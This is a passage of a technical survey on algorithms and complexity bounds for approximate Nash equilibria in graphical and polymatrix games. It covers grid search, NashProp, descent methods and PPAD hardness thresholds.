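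Vickrey and Koller solve the problem by variable elimination. The algorithm eliminates one player at a time, replacing all the constraints that involve that player with a single constraint on the other players in them. The new constraint allows a combination of the other players' strategies if some strategy of the eliminated player satisfies all the old constraints. When one player is left, the algorithm picks an allowed strategy for that player, then chooses strategies for the eliminated players in reverse order. On a tree, eliminating the outermost players first is almost the same as running TreeNash.

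### Four players in a ring

Suppose four players sit in a ring and each shows heads or tails. Players 1, 2 and 3 each want to match the next player, but player 4 wants to differ from player 1. A player receives 1 for success and 0 for failure. With s = 2, the possible probabilities of heads are 0, 1/2 and 1. Let ε = 0.1.

A player whose target shows heads with probability 1/2 can play any strategy. If the target always shows the same side, the player must always show the side that wins, because showing each side with probability 1/2 would give a regret of 1/2.

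Eliminating player 4 produces a new constraint on players 1 and 3. If player 1 always shows tails, player 4 must show heads, and so must player 3. Eliminating player 3 then passes the condition on to player 2.

| Player 1's probability of heads | Allowed for player 3 | Allowed for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | any | any |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 wants to match player 2, which rules out the first and last rows, so player 1 must use 1/2. Player 1 accepts this only if player 2 also uses 1/2. By the same reasoning, players 3 and 4 must use 1/2.

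The ring takes more work than a tree because player 1's strategy stays in every table until the end. Each elimination before the last requires checking 3³ = 27 combinations. With four players the total is 63 checks, not much less than the 81 needed to check every profile, but a similar ring of 20 players needs only 495 instead of about 3.5 billion.

With s = 3, the grid excludes 1/2 and the search finds nothing at ε = 0.1. Vickrey and Koller's second method, cost minimisation, still returns an answer. Its tables store regrets instead of yes/no entries, and each elimination keeps the smallest achievable value of the largest regret. In this game it would find a 2/9-equilibrium, for example the profile where everyone shows heads with probability 2/3, and 2/9 is the smallest ε that any profile on this grid achieves.

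### Treewidth and the constraint graph

Each player's payoff in this ring depends on only one neighbour. If payoffs depend on both neighbours, each constraint covers three players, and eliminating one player from a long ring involves five: that player, the next two in the ring, and the two at the far end of the eliminated stretch, whose strategies the tables must retain. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the rounding theorem requires 21 grid strategies per player, so each elimination checks up to 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, combinations.

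The amount of computation elimination needs depends on the treewidth of the constraint graph, which joins any two players who appear in the same constraint. This graph has more edges than the game graph, because two neighbours of the same player share that player's constraint even if they do not affect each other. A long ring has treewidth 2, but its constraint graph has treewidth 4. The difference is greatest in a star, whose game graph has treewidth 1. The centre's constraint covers everyone, so the constraint graph joins every pair of players and has treewidth d.

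A tree decomposition of the game graph arranges the players in overlapping bags. In general, adding every player's neighbours to each bag that contains the player gives a tree decomposition of the constraint graph. If the game graph has treewidth w, the original bags hold at most w+1 players, so the enlarged bags hold at most (w+1)(d+1). Treewidth can therefore grow by a factor of about d.

Hypertree width avoids some of this growth by counting how many neighbourhoods are needed to cover each bag instead of how many players it contains. A star has hypertree width 1, since the centre's neighbourhood covers everyone. The enlarged bags show that hypertree width is at most w+1 for any graph.

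### When the search is efficient

A bag covered by h neighbourhoods has at most g^((d+1)h) combinations to consider, where g is the number of grid strategies per player. Combining adjacent bags raises the exponent to (d+1)(h+1). Ortiz substitutes his bound on the grid and adds the time for finding the decomposition. With L = m(d+1), the total is of order

n^(2h+2) + n·L·(L/ε)^(L(h+1))·log(L/ε).

If m, d and h are all bounded, the running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε, so the search is an FPTAS. The other guarantees allow one or more of these quantities to grow.

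| Guarantee | Actions m and neighbours d | Width |
|---|---|---|
| FPTAS | Bounded | Bounded hypertree width |
| PTAS | L·log L at most of order log n | Bounded hypertree width |
| PTAS | Bounded | Constraint graph of treewidth O(log n) |
| QPTAS | L·log L at most of order log n | Hypertree width at most a power of log n |

The third row comes from the standard elimination algorithm, which takes about n·g^(w′+1) steps on a constraint graph of treewidth w′. When w′ is of order log n, the running time is n^(O(log(1/ε))), which gives only a PTAS. Since d is bounded, a game graph of treewidth O(log n) is enough. Daskalakis (2005), in *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields*, had already shown that pure equilibria are tractable at this treewidth by translating games into Markov random fields.

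### New bounds for pure equilibria

Because the grid search is a search for pure equilibria, faster algorithms for pure equilibria can speed it up. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, improved the standard algorithm, which stores the strategies of every player in a bag and all their neighbours. For α actions per player, its running time is α^((d+1)w) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the game. Their versions replace the exponent (d+1)w with one of the following:

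- ⌊2d/3 + 1⌋ times the treewidth
- ⌊d/2 + 1⌋ times the pathwidth
- the cutwidth, which is the largest number of links crossing any point when the players stand in the best possible line (mutual influence counts as two links)

The improvement for pathwidth comes from storing only the smaller part of each neighbourhood. As the algorithm moves along a path of bags, it first stores the neighbours of a player that have already appeared. Once these make up at least half the neighbourhood, it replaces them with the remaining neighbours, trying all strategies for these. An extra bag at the switch contains the whole neighbourhood, so the algorithm can check the player's constraint there. In a tree of bags, three branches can meet with a third of the neighbours in each, so the algorithm may have to store two thirds of them.

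These algorithms also work for approximate best responses. They require only that each constraint cover one neighbourhood, so the constraint can allow a regret of up to ε, with α set to g, the number of grid strategies. For a graph of pathwidth 5 in which each player has three neighbours, the exponent of g falls from 20 to 10, apart from a small additional term that depends only on d.

Lampis and Lu also proved that their pathwidth algorithm for odd d and their cutwidth algorithm are the best possible under an assumption about the satisfiability problem. They left open whether the two thirds for treewidth can be reduced to one half.

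### An earlier algorithm and its error

Thomas (2011), in *Games on Graphs*, claimed a much larger improvement: an algorithm whose exponent depends on treewidth but not on d, except unavoidably through the size of the payoff tables. A journal version with Jan van Leeuwen followed in 2015. Lampis and Lu show that the algorithm is wrong by giving a four-player counterexample.

Two of the players affect each other, and both also respond to two outsiders. If the outsiders choose the same action, the first player wants to match the second, and the second wants to differ from the first. If the outsiders choose different actions, these preferences reverse. Either way, the two players are playing matching pennies, so no pure equilibrium exists. When the algorithm drops the first outsider, it records no restriction on the two players, because the second outsider could still make either preference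 apply. It therefore lacks the information it needs when it reaches the second outsider, and it wrongly reports a pure equilibrium.

No repair is likely to give the claimed running time. Lampis and Lu prove that finding a pure equilibrium is W[1]-hard with treewidth as the parameter, even with two actions per player. So, under a standard assumption, the exponent of the input size in the running time must depend on treewidth. Thomas had proved W[1]-hardness only for games with an unlimited number of actions.

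The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices are divided into q groups has one vertex in each group such that the chosen vertices are pairwise adjacent. A group of 1,000 vertices becomes ten players, whose actions encode the chosen vertex in binary. Three more players are added for each pair of groups. One of them, the checking player, prefers action 1 exactly when the two chosen vertices are adjacent. The other two have a matching-pennies conflict unless the checking player chooses action 1, so a pure equilibrium exists only if every check succeeds. Every edge of the game graph touches one of these 3q(q−1)/2 added players, so the treewidth is bounded by a function of q alone.

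This hardness result carries over to the grid of resolution 1, which contains only pure strategies, but not to grids fine enough for the rounding theorem. An ε-equilibrium always exists on those finer grids, so deciding existence is trivial. The construction also fails on them, because the matching-pennies players can randomise equally and no longer force the checking player to choose action 1. The proof that the new exponents are optimal also concerns deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists, so it does not rule out a faster search for approximate equilibria.

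### Passing tables around a cycle

Even the improved exponents are too large for some modest graphs. For example, suppose 100 players are arranged in a 10-by-10 grid and each interacts with those directly above, below, left and right. Eliminating the players row by row requires tracking about two rows at a time. With six strategies per player, two rows have 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, combinations. Hardness results such as those in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022) suggest that no method is fast on every graph.

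*Nash Propagation for Loopy Graphical Games* (Ortiz and Kearns, 2002) introduces NashProp, which works directly on the original graph. In its first phase, every player repeatedly sends each neighbour a table like those in TreeNash.

1. Fill every table with 1s.
2. In each round, player V recomputes its table for each neighbour W. The entry for (w, v) stays at 1 if V's other neighbours have strategies that V's latest tables from them allow alongside v, and v is within ε of a best response to those strategies and w.
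3. Stop when a round changes nothing.

Entries can change from 1 to 0 but never back, so this phase always ends. It never removes an ε-equilibrium on the grid, because the strategies in such a profile keep one another's entries at 1 in every round. A graph of n players with at most d neighbours each has at most n·d·g² table entries. Each round before the last changes at least one of them, so the number of rounds is limited. For fixed m, the phase takes polynomial time even on the original grid of Kearns and colleagues, and Ortiz noted in 2014 that his coarser grid makes the tables much smaller.

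The second phase looks for a profile that the tables allow. It assigns compatible strategies to one player and its neighbours, then moves from player to player, assigning strategies to any neighbours that don't have one yet. This always succeeds on a tree if the grid contains an ε-equilibrium. If the graph has a cycle, however, the algorithm can return to a player whose neighbours already have incompatible strategies. It then has to backtrack and try another choice, which may take exponential time.

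The four-player ring shows how this happens. After the first phase, all three strategies are still possible for every player, since each has some acceptable choice for its neighbours. Suppose the second phase starts with player 1 always showing tails. Player 4 must then show heads, and player 2 can show tails. But player 3 must show heads to match player 4, which makes player 2's choice wrong. Changing player 2 to 1/2 doesn't help, because player 2 is willing to randomise only if player 3 does too. Starting with heads fails in the same way, so the algorithm succeeds only once it tries 1/2 for player 1.

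### NashProp in experiments

Ortiz and Kearns tested NashProp on games with 5 to 100 players and two actions per player. The graphs were simple cycles, cycles with added chords, grids, and rings of rings. Some games had random payoffs. In others, each player strongly preferred one action except under a few combinations of the neighbours' actions.

The experiments did not use backtracking, yet the second phase failed in only 3% of 3,000 runs. In the successful runs, both phases finished in fewer than a dozen rounds, even on 100-player grids and chordal cycles, where ε was 0.2 and probabilities were in steps of 0.2. The general bound for a 100-player grid with six strategies per player is 14,400 rounds, so it is a poor guide to how many rounds these games need.

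The value of the first phase varied widely. In one game with nine players, it left only the unique equilibrium, so the second phase had nothing to search. On grids with random payoffs it removed very little, because when a player has several neighbours, some combination of their strategies usually justifies any given strategy of the player. The second phase still found an equilibrium quickly on these grids. Games with random payoffs may have many approximate equilibria, so these tests don't show how NashProp would do on games designed to be hard.

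### Other constraint-based solvers

Vickrey and Koller's main test was a Road game, in which landowners on both sides of a road each choose one of three things to build. An owner's payoff depends on the plots to the north, to the south and across the road. Elimination suits this graph because its width stays constant as the road gets longer. In one version, which always has a pure equilibrium, cost minimisation over pure strategies solved a 200-player game in about a second.

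In another version, each owner plays rock, paper, scissors with every neighbour, so no pure equilibrium exists. Cost minimisation used probabilities in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 strategies per player. The running time grew roughly linearly with the length of the road, and the largest regrets among the methods tested were about 10% of the maximum payoff. For comparison, Vickrey and Koller converted Road games to normal form and ran Gambit, a general game-solving package, which took 20 seconds with two players, almost eight minutes with four and about two and a half hours with six.

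They also tried rings of rings with up to 400 players and random payoffs, and found good approximate equilibria with only six strategies per player. A separate test of 1,000 simple rings of 20 players suggests that such a coarse grid was enough because pure strategies alone often come close to an equilibrium. With only pure strategies, the smallest achievable maximum regret was zero in 23.9% of the games and above 0.1 in only 4.6%.

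Soni and colleagues reformulated the constraint problem so that each variable describes a whole neighbourhood. Neighbouring variables then only have to assign the same strategies to the players they share. Their solver, PureProp, first discards neighbourhood profiles in which the central player's regret exceeds ε. It then repeatedly removes any profile incompatible with all of a neighbour's remaining profiles, and finally runs a backtracking search. With suitable orderings, it reproduces both TreeNash and NashProp.

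The experiments with PureProp used games in which people decide whether to attend a party, depending on which acquaintances go and on a private cost. The discretisation grid consists of cost thresholds instead of probabilities. The time to find one equilibrium grew linearly with the number of players on every type of graph tested, but was longer when players had more neighbours. In searches for all equilibria, the middle step saved much time on ring graphs but little on grid graphs with fewer than 100 players.

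Later solvers have handled more players when they only need to find pure equilibria. *Constraint Games* (Lallouet, 2017) reports finding all the pure equilibria of some games with 200 players and solving some graphical games with 2,000.

Most of these experiments used grids much coarser than the theory of the time required. For a Road game with two actions and ε = 0.2, Vickrey and Koller calculated that a guarantee would take about 1,250 strategies per player, whereas the largest-remainder bound requires only 16.

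## Is there a faster method than searching a grid?

Faster methods exist for large errors, but probably not for small ones. In two-player games, polynomial-time algorithms that never list candidate strategies reach an ε of about 0.31. If a hypothesis about PPAD holds, then below some smaller, unknown constant every algorithm needs about as long as the sampling search of Lipton and colleagues. In graphical and polymatrix games with two actions per player, researchers have found the exact boundary between easy and hard values of ε in several cases.

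### Descent instead of search

The best two-player algorithms start from a pair of mixed strategies and repeatedly improve it, a method that Tsaknakis and Spirakis introduced. At each step, a linear program finds the change to both strategies that reduces the larger of the two players' regrets fastest, and the algorithm moves a short way in that direction. It stops when no direction noticeably reduces the larger regret.

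The regret can still be large at that point. The larger of the two players' regrets is convex in each player's strategy separately but not in both together, so the descent can get stuck above the minimum. The last linear program also produces an alternative strategy for each player, made up of near-best responses, and the algorithm therefore has a second phase that uses these alternatives to construct a pair of strategies with a lower regret.

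Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached a guarantee of 0.3393 this way, after simpler methods had lowered it from 0.75 to 0.364. (Guarantees from descent hold up to an arbitrarily small added constant.) This was the best guarantee for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3 with a better second phase. In some games these two algorithms do no better than their guarantees, so a sharper analysis could not lower either figure.

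*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) achieves a guarantee of 0.30954 with a new second phase. Li and Li began the work after Davit Gondauri wrote to them about a preprint with a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10^−45. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) cites a later result by Gondauri that lowers the guarantee to 0.30919.

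The proof follows LegoNE, a framework that partly automates such analyses. For example, the proof for the three-action method for ε = 1/2 uses only a few facts, such as that a best response earns at least as much as any other action, and that an equal mix of two strategies earns the average of their payoffs. LegoNE replaces every payoff and regret in these facts with a real variable, and an optimiser then finds the largest final regret consistent with them. The number of variables depends on the steps of the algorithm, not the number of actions, so one finite calculation gives a guarantee for games of every size.

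Descent is much faster than searching a grid. With 100 actions per player and ε = 0.31, even the smallest sampling bound leaves about 4 × 10^123 pairs of grid strategies to search, whereas descent runs in time polynomial in the size of the payoff tables. But no known polynomial-time method, including descent, guarantees an approximation of ε = 0.1.

### Adding players one at a time

Briest et al. and Hémon et al. showed how to extend any such algorithm to one more player. Suppose an algorithm achieves error α for n players. Fix an arbitrary action s for the new player, find an α-equilibrium among the others, and let b be the new player's best response to it. The new player then plays s with probability θ = 1/(2−α) and b otherwise.

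The new player's regret is at most θ, because b is a best response. The other players have a regret of at most α while the new player plays s, and at most 1 otherwise, so theirs is at most

θα + (1−θ) = θ.

Each time an algorithm with error α is extended to one more player, 1/(1−α) increases by 1. Starting from one player with no error, this gives an error of 1 − 1/n for n players. Starting from a better algorithm for a few players helps only slightly. Li, Li and Deng used LegoNE and a large language model to find a three-player algorithm with an error of 1/2, compared with 0.6 from extending the two-player guarantee of 1/3. Extending their algorithm gives an error of 1 − 1/(n−1) for n players.

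Tang and colleagues improve on repeated extension when n is large, reaching a guarantee of 1 − σ/n for any fixed σ below about 1.5867. When descent stalls, their algorithm makes a repair by shifting some players towards better responses, then resumes descent. It records how much it has used each player so that later repairs rely more on others. They prove that the process ends in polynomial time using a quantity that combines the largest regret with this record. The improvement is small in absolute terms. With 1,000 players, if that is enough for the theorem to apply, the guarantee falls from 0.9990 to 0.9984.

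### Packing a large game into two players

The proof that rules out an FPTAS for two-player games uses errors that shrink as the game grows. According to *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026), reaching such small errors is PPAD-hard even when all payoffs are 0 or 1 and no row or column of either table has more than three 1s. But for any constant ε, uniform play is an ε-equilibrium of every large enough game of this kind.

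Hardness at a constant ε needs a stronger assumption than that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. The sampling search takes only quasi-polynomial time, so if the problem were PPAD-complete at a constant ε, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD states that solving End of the Line takes time

2^(Ω̃(ℓ)),

where ℓ is the combined length of the two circuits and the tilde allows for factors that are powers of log ℓ. Under this hypothesis, Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game takes quasi-polynomial time. The sampling search is therefore close to the best possible for that ε.

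An earlier proof by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein shows how a two-player game can encode a polymatrix game with many more players. For example, the polymatrix game might have 10,000 players on the left and 10,000 on the right, each with two actions and three neighbours on the opposite side. The construction divides each side into 100 blocks of 100 players. In the new game, player 1 chooses a left block and an action for each of its members, and player 2 does the same on the right. Player 1 receives the total that the members of the chosen left block earn from those of the chosen right block, and player 2 receives the total that the right members earn from the left. Additional payoffs keep both players choosing among their blocks almost uniformly.

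With 30,000 links and 10,000 pairs of blocks, a pair has three links on average, which is enough for the payoffs to carry information. The technique is called birthday repetition after the birthday paradox, in which even small random groups are likely to contain a match.

Each player of the new game has 100 × 2^100 actions, or about 10^32. If the original game takes about 2^10,000 steps to solve, that is roughly the 94th power of the number of actions. In general, a game with r players on each side becomes a game with about m = 2^(√r) actions per player. A solution time of 2^r is then about m^(log₂ m), which has the same form as the time for the sampling search.

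Player 1's mixed strategy gives how often each left member plays each action, so an equilibrium of the new game translates back into strategies for all 20,000 players. But player 1 cares only about a total, so a small regret for player 1 limits only the members' average regret, and a few members may still have large regrets. The original game must therefore be hard to solve even when an algorithm may ignore a small fraction of the players. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture states that such games exist for some constant error and some constant fraction. It is named after the PCP theorem, which implies that for some NP-complete problems it is hard to satisfy even nearly all the constraints. Rubinstein's 2016 theorem does not need the conjecture.

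### How hardness grows as ε shrinks

Birthday repetition gives a lower bound of only about m^(log m/ε), whereas the exponent of the sampling search's running time has a factor of 1/ε². If each block contains t of the r members, the average number of links between two blocks is proportional to t²/r, and the payoffs shrink in the same proportion. An error of ε in the new game therefore gives useful information about the old one only if t²/r is at least of order ε. Since log m is roughly t, r can be at most about (log m)²/ε, which limits the lower bound to the one above.

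In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Noah Golowich closed this gap with blocks of unequal size. Player 1 has t large blocks of h members and player 2 has h small blocks of t members, where t × h is about r. Player 2 can choose any of the 2^t combinations of actions for a small block. Allowing all 2^h combinations for a large block would give player 1 far too many actions, so player 1 chooses from a selection of about 2^t of them, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

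Mixtures of the selected combinations can still represent any strategies for the members that are close enough to 50–50. The construction therefore stores a scaled-down copy of each strategy, and other payoffs deter player 1 from leaving the range that the selection can represent. The payoffs now shrink by a factor of about t/√r. If r is a million and t is 10, that is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for equal blocks of ten (ignoring constants). The largest usable r rises to about (log m)²/ε², and the lower bound becomes

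m^((log m/ε²)^(1−o(1))),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0.

The bound holds when ε tends to 0 more slowly than 1/√m. For smaller ε, the sampling search takes longer than finding an exact equilibrium by solving a linear program for each of the roughly 4^m pairs of supports. So if the assumptions behind the proof are true, no algorithm can avoid the 1/ε² in the exponent, even if it reads the payoffs.

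### Hard errors close to 1

With enough players, even a very rough approximate equilibrium is hard to compute. Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026 that, under the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, for every constant ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. This range of ε can't be extended, because every profile is a 1-equilibrium.

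The proof starts from a two-player game G for which finding an approximate equilibrium is already hard at some small error, and uses it to build a game H with C players. Each player of H submits a list of pairs, one for each round of a filtering process, where a pair consists of one action for each player of G.

1. Every list starts with weight 1.
2. In each round, take the pairs that the lists contain for that round, weighted by the lists' current weights. The frequency of each action gives a mixed strategy for each player of G. The score of a pair is the average payoff that its two actions earn against these strategies.
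3. Reduce the weights of the lowest-scoring lists until the total weight has fallen to a fixed fraction of its value, say 95%.
4. After the last round, each player whose list has never lost any weight receives 1, and the others receive 0.

After 59 rounds, less than 5% of the total weight remains, so the players' average payoff is below 0.05. Suppose the strategies from step 2 do not pass a test for being an approximate equilibrium of G in any round. Then in every round, pairs that score clearly below the best pair hold more than a tenth of the weight. The filter removes only a twentieth of the weight, so a list with the best pair in every round would never lose weight.

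Any player could switch to that list and receive 1 almost every time, provided C is large enough that one player's switch and the randomness of the others' choices barely change the scores. The average regret would then be above 0.9, so in a 0.9-equilibrium at least one round must pass the test. The strategies in that round are an approximate equilibrium of G.

The numbers of players and rounds do not depend on how many actions G has, so the table for H is only polynomially larger than the tables for G. But the polynomial is enormous, since there are 10^236 possible lists if each player of G has 100 actions. The result also covers weak approximate equilibria, for any fixed fraction of exceptions below 1.

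This means that no single constant below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players. The algorithms that reach 1 − 1/n are consistent with this, because their guarantee approaches 1 as n grows.

### Graphical games and Pure-Circuit

A graphical game can have many players and still have a short description, and finding an approximate equilibrium with constant error is hard under the ordinary assumption that PPAD-complete problems are hard. When each player has two actions, uniform play is always a 1/2-equilibrium, because everyone plays a best response at least half the time. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* proves that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/2. Finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1, and any strategy profile satisfies the definition at ε = 1.

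The proofs use a problem called Pure-Circuit. Each variable takes the value 0, 1 or ⊥ ("undecided") and is the output of exactly one gate. The gates may form cycles.

- A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either input is 0.
- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or 1 to both outputs. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

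In all other cases the outputs can take any value. Finding a solution is PPAD-complete, but without PURIFY, setting every variable to ⊥ would be a solution.

To turn a circuit into a game, we give each variable a player with actions zero and one. Always playing zero represents 0, always playing one represents 1, and mixing represents ⊥. For a NOT gate, the output player receives a payoff of 1 for playing the opposite action to the input player.

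PURIFY needs a more complex construction. If each player's payoff may depend on d others, the construction adds d helper players, each of whom receives 1 for matching the input player. The first output player receives 1 for playing zero if at least one helper plays zero, and λ = 1 − 2/(2^d + 1) for playing one if all the helpers play one. The second output player has the same payoffs with zero and one exchanged.

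A definite input passes through unchanged, because all the helpers copy it and each output player then strictly prefers the same action. If the input player mixes, the helpers may play anything, but the probability that they all play zero and the probability that they all play one cannot both exceed 1/2^d. With d = 2 and both helpers playing each action half the time, the first output player earns 0.75 from zero and 0.15 from one, a difference of 0.6, which equals λ for d = 2. In general, at least one output player has an action that is better than the other by at least λ, so if ε is below λ, that player must play that action with certainty in any well-supported ε-equilibrium.

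A simple algorithm reaches λ itself by repeatedly finding a player with an action that is within λ of the best whatever the others do, and fixing that action. When no such player is left, the remaining players choose each of their actions with equal probability. When each player is affected by at most d others, the boundary for well-supported equilibria is therefore exactly 1 − 2/(2^d + 1), which is 0.6 for d = 2, 0.78 for d = 3 and 0.94 for d = 5.

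Hardness also applies to games with more actions, because the extra actions can duplicate the original two. The researchers who introduced Pure-Circuit conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm can also achieve an error of 1/2 when players have any number of actions. Deng and colleagues point out that their result refutes this conjecture if the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD holds, because a game with a constant number of players is also a graphical game of constant degree.

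### Polymatrix games

Polymatrix games allow smaller errors because a player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs against each neighbour. For two actions and well-supported equilibria, the boundary is 1/3, and the same kind of algorithm reaches it. If neither of a player's actions is within ε of the best in every case, the difference between their payoffs goes above ε and below −ε as the neighbours' strategies vary, while staying between −1 and 1. When all the undecided neighbours play uniformly, the difference is at the midpoint of its range, which is less than (1−ε)/2 away from zero. That is at most ε when ε is at least 1/3, so both actions are within ε of the best.

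For two-action games, finding an ordinary ε-equilibrium is hard when ε is below about 0.088 and an error of 0.191 is achievable, but the range between is unresolved. The algorithm in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, by Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, uses only three mixed strategies, which play the first action with probability p, 1/2 or 1−p. It starts with every player undecided, and commits a player to p or 1−p once the other players' commitments ensure that one action is at least as good as the other, however the undecided players end up playing. Players who are still undecided at the end use 1/2. The algorithm is fast because it never has to revise a commitment.

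Payoffs differ by at most 1, so a committed player loses at most p by playing the worse action with that probability. An undecided player's regret is at most

(1−2p)/(4(1−p)).

With p = 0, the committed players would have no regret, but the bound on the undecided players' regret would be 1/4. Raising p keeps the committed players closer to 1/2, which narrows the range of payoffs that undecided players face. The regret bounds for the two groups are equal at p = (3−√5)/4, or about 0.191.

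Deligkas, Fearnley, Savani and Spirakis use descent to reach an error of 1/2 for any number of players and actions. Researchers also use hardness results for polymatrix games to prove that other problems are hard. For example, *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi, 2026) uses one to prove that some markets with only two competing firms each are PPAD-hard to solve at a fixed error.

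### A threshold for generalized circuits

Before Pure-Circuit, most hardness proofs for constant errors started from generalized circuits, which Chen, Deng and Teng introduced for their theorem on two-player games. The variables in these circuits take values between 0 and 1, and the gates add, subtract, compare and perform logical operations, each with an error of at most ε. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that finding a solution is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time when ε is 1/6 or more. Researchers had known only that the problem is hard for ε below 1/10 and trivial for ε of 1/2 or more.

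The hardness proof builds a PURIFY gate from generalized gates, whose errors lead to the figure 1/6. In one version, the PURIFY gate must correctly compare an input of at least 1−ε with an internal value that should be 0 but may be as large as 4ε. The difference can be as small as 1−5ε, and a comparison gate is reliable only if the difference exceeds ε, which requires ε < 1/6.

Because of this threshold, a reduction from generalized circuits cannot start from an error of 1/6 or more, so proofs of hardness up to 1/2 or 1 must reduce from Pure-Circuit or another problem. The method of propagating commitments in the polynomial-time half of the theorem also led to the 0.191 algorithm.

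Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos also consider games in which each player's payoff depends on at most two others and the number of actions is constant. Their algorithm sets aside at most about a quarter of the players and gives them arbitrary actions. This splits the rest into clusters of at most about log₂ n players, which can be solved one after another. In a graphical game, the algorithm solves each cluster by trying every profile on a grid whose resolution depends only on ε and the number of actions. This takes polynomial time because the clusters are so small. At least about three quarters of the players then use only actions within ε of the best.

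The table sets the errors known to be hard against those that polynomial-time algorithms achieve, leaving out arbitrarily small added constants.

| Game | Equilibrium | Hard errors | Achievable | Hardness assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | ε | Up to some unknown constant | 0.309 | Exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD |
| Three players | ε | At least as for two players | 1/2 | The same |
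| n players | ε | Any constant below 1, if n is large enough | 1 − 1.5867/n for large n | The same |
| Graphical, two actions | ε | Below 1/2 | 1/2 | PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Graphical, two actions, d ≥ 2 | Well-supported | Below 1 − 2/(2^d + 1) | 1 − 2/(2^d + 1) | The same |
| Polymatrix, two actions | ε | Below 0.088 | 0.191 | The same |
| Polymatrix, two actions | Well-supported | Below 1/3 | 1/3 | The same |
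| Polymatrix, any number of actions | ε | Below 0.088 | 1/2 | The same |

### The assumptions after October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Until then, as *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) explains, results that relied on the conjecture were open to the objections that it might be false or might be unnecessary, as it turned out to be for two-player games. Those results, which include the hardness of certain equilibria in stochastic games (where play moves between states) and in Hylland–Zeckhauser markets, now need only the assumption that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. The same paper notes that the conjecture is equivalent to the hardness of weak approximate equilibria in polymatrix games, so finding these equilibria is now known to be PPAD-hard for some constants as well.

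Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any fraction below four fifths, satisfies that fraction of the gates in a generalized circuit, however small ε is. The fraction of violated gates in the conjecture can therefore be at most one fifth, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

OpenAI's proof also lengthens a problem only by logarithmic factors, so an exponential lower bound for End of the Line becomes a nearly exponential one for the polymatrix games that Golowich converts into two-player games. He stated his bound for shrinking ε under both assumptions, but it now needs only the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

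Later that month, two AI-generated proofs refuted the original exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true, takes time that grows at least like 2^(cv) for v variables and some constant c > 0. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm with a smaller exponent. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. It gives a deterministic algorithm that also counts the solutions, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean.

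The consequences are purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. But every lower bound that assumes the hypothesis is no longer justified. Among the results above, this affects only a companion theorem in Golowich's paper. The theorem is about free games, in which two cooperating players answer independent random questions without communicating. Its proof could start from the weaker hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(v^(1−η)) for any constant η > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, because they reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors.

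The new algorithms don't refute the PPAD version either, for the same reason. A formula with about ℓ variables can express that a vertex is the end of a path, so the algorithms solve End of the Line in 2^(o(ℓ)) time. They would therefore also refute a hypothesis that the problem requires 2^(cℓ) time. But the tilde in 2^(Ω̃(ℓ)) already allows for logarithmic savings in the exponent, as Deng and colleagues note. An algorithm for 3-SAT running in 2^(v^0.9) time would refute the PPAD version too.

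## Can the grid list every equilibrium or find the best one?

Descent and the other fast methods return one approximate equilibrium, and the user can't choose which one. A full grid search finds a point near every exact equilibrium, so it can look for one with a high total payoff or some other property. However, it may also find approximate equilibria that are far from every exact one. For two players with many actions, finding a nearly best approximate equilibrium appears to be harder than finding any approximate equilibrium.

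### What the list contains

If the resolution s is at least md/(2ε), every exact equilibrium has a nearby grid point that passes the test, meaning that no player's regret exceeds ε. A search that keeps every passing point therefore keeps one near each exact equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues proved this for the tables of TreeNash on a finer grid.

The tables can describe far more equilibria than it would be practical to list. Suppose 40 players form 20 separate pairs, and the members of each pair receive 1 for going to the same place and 0 otherwise. Each pair has three exact equilibria: both go to the café, both go to the park, or each chooses with equal probability. The whole game therefore has 3^20 exact equilibria, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.1, TreeNash covers them all with one 121-entry table per pair.

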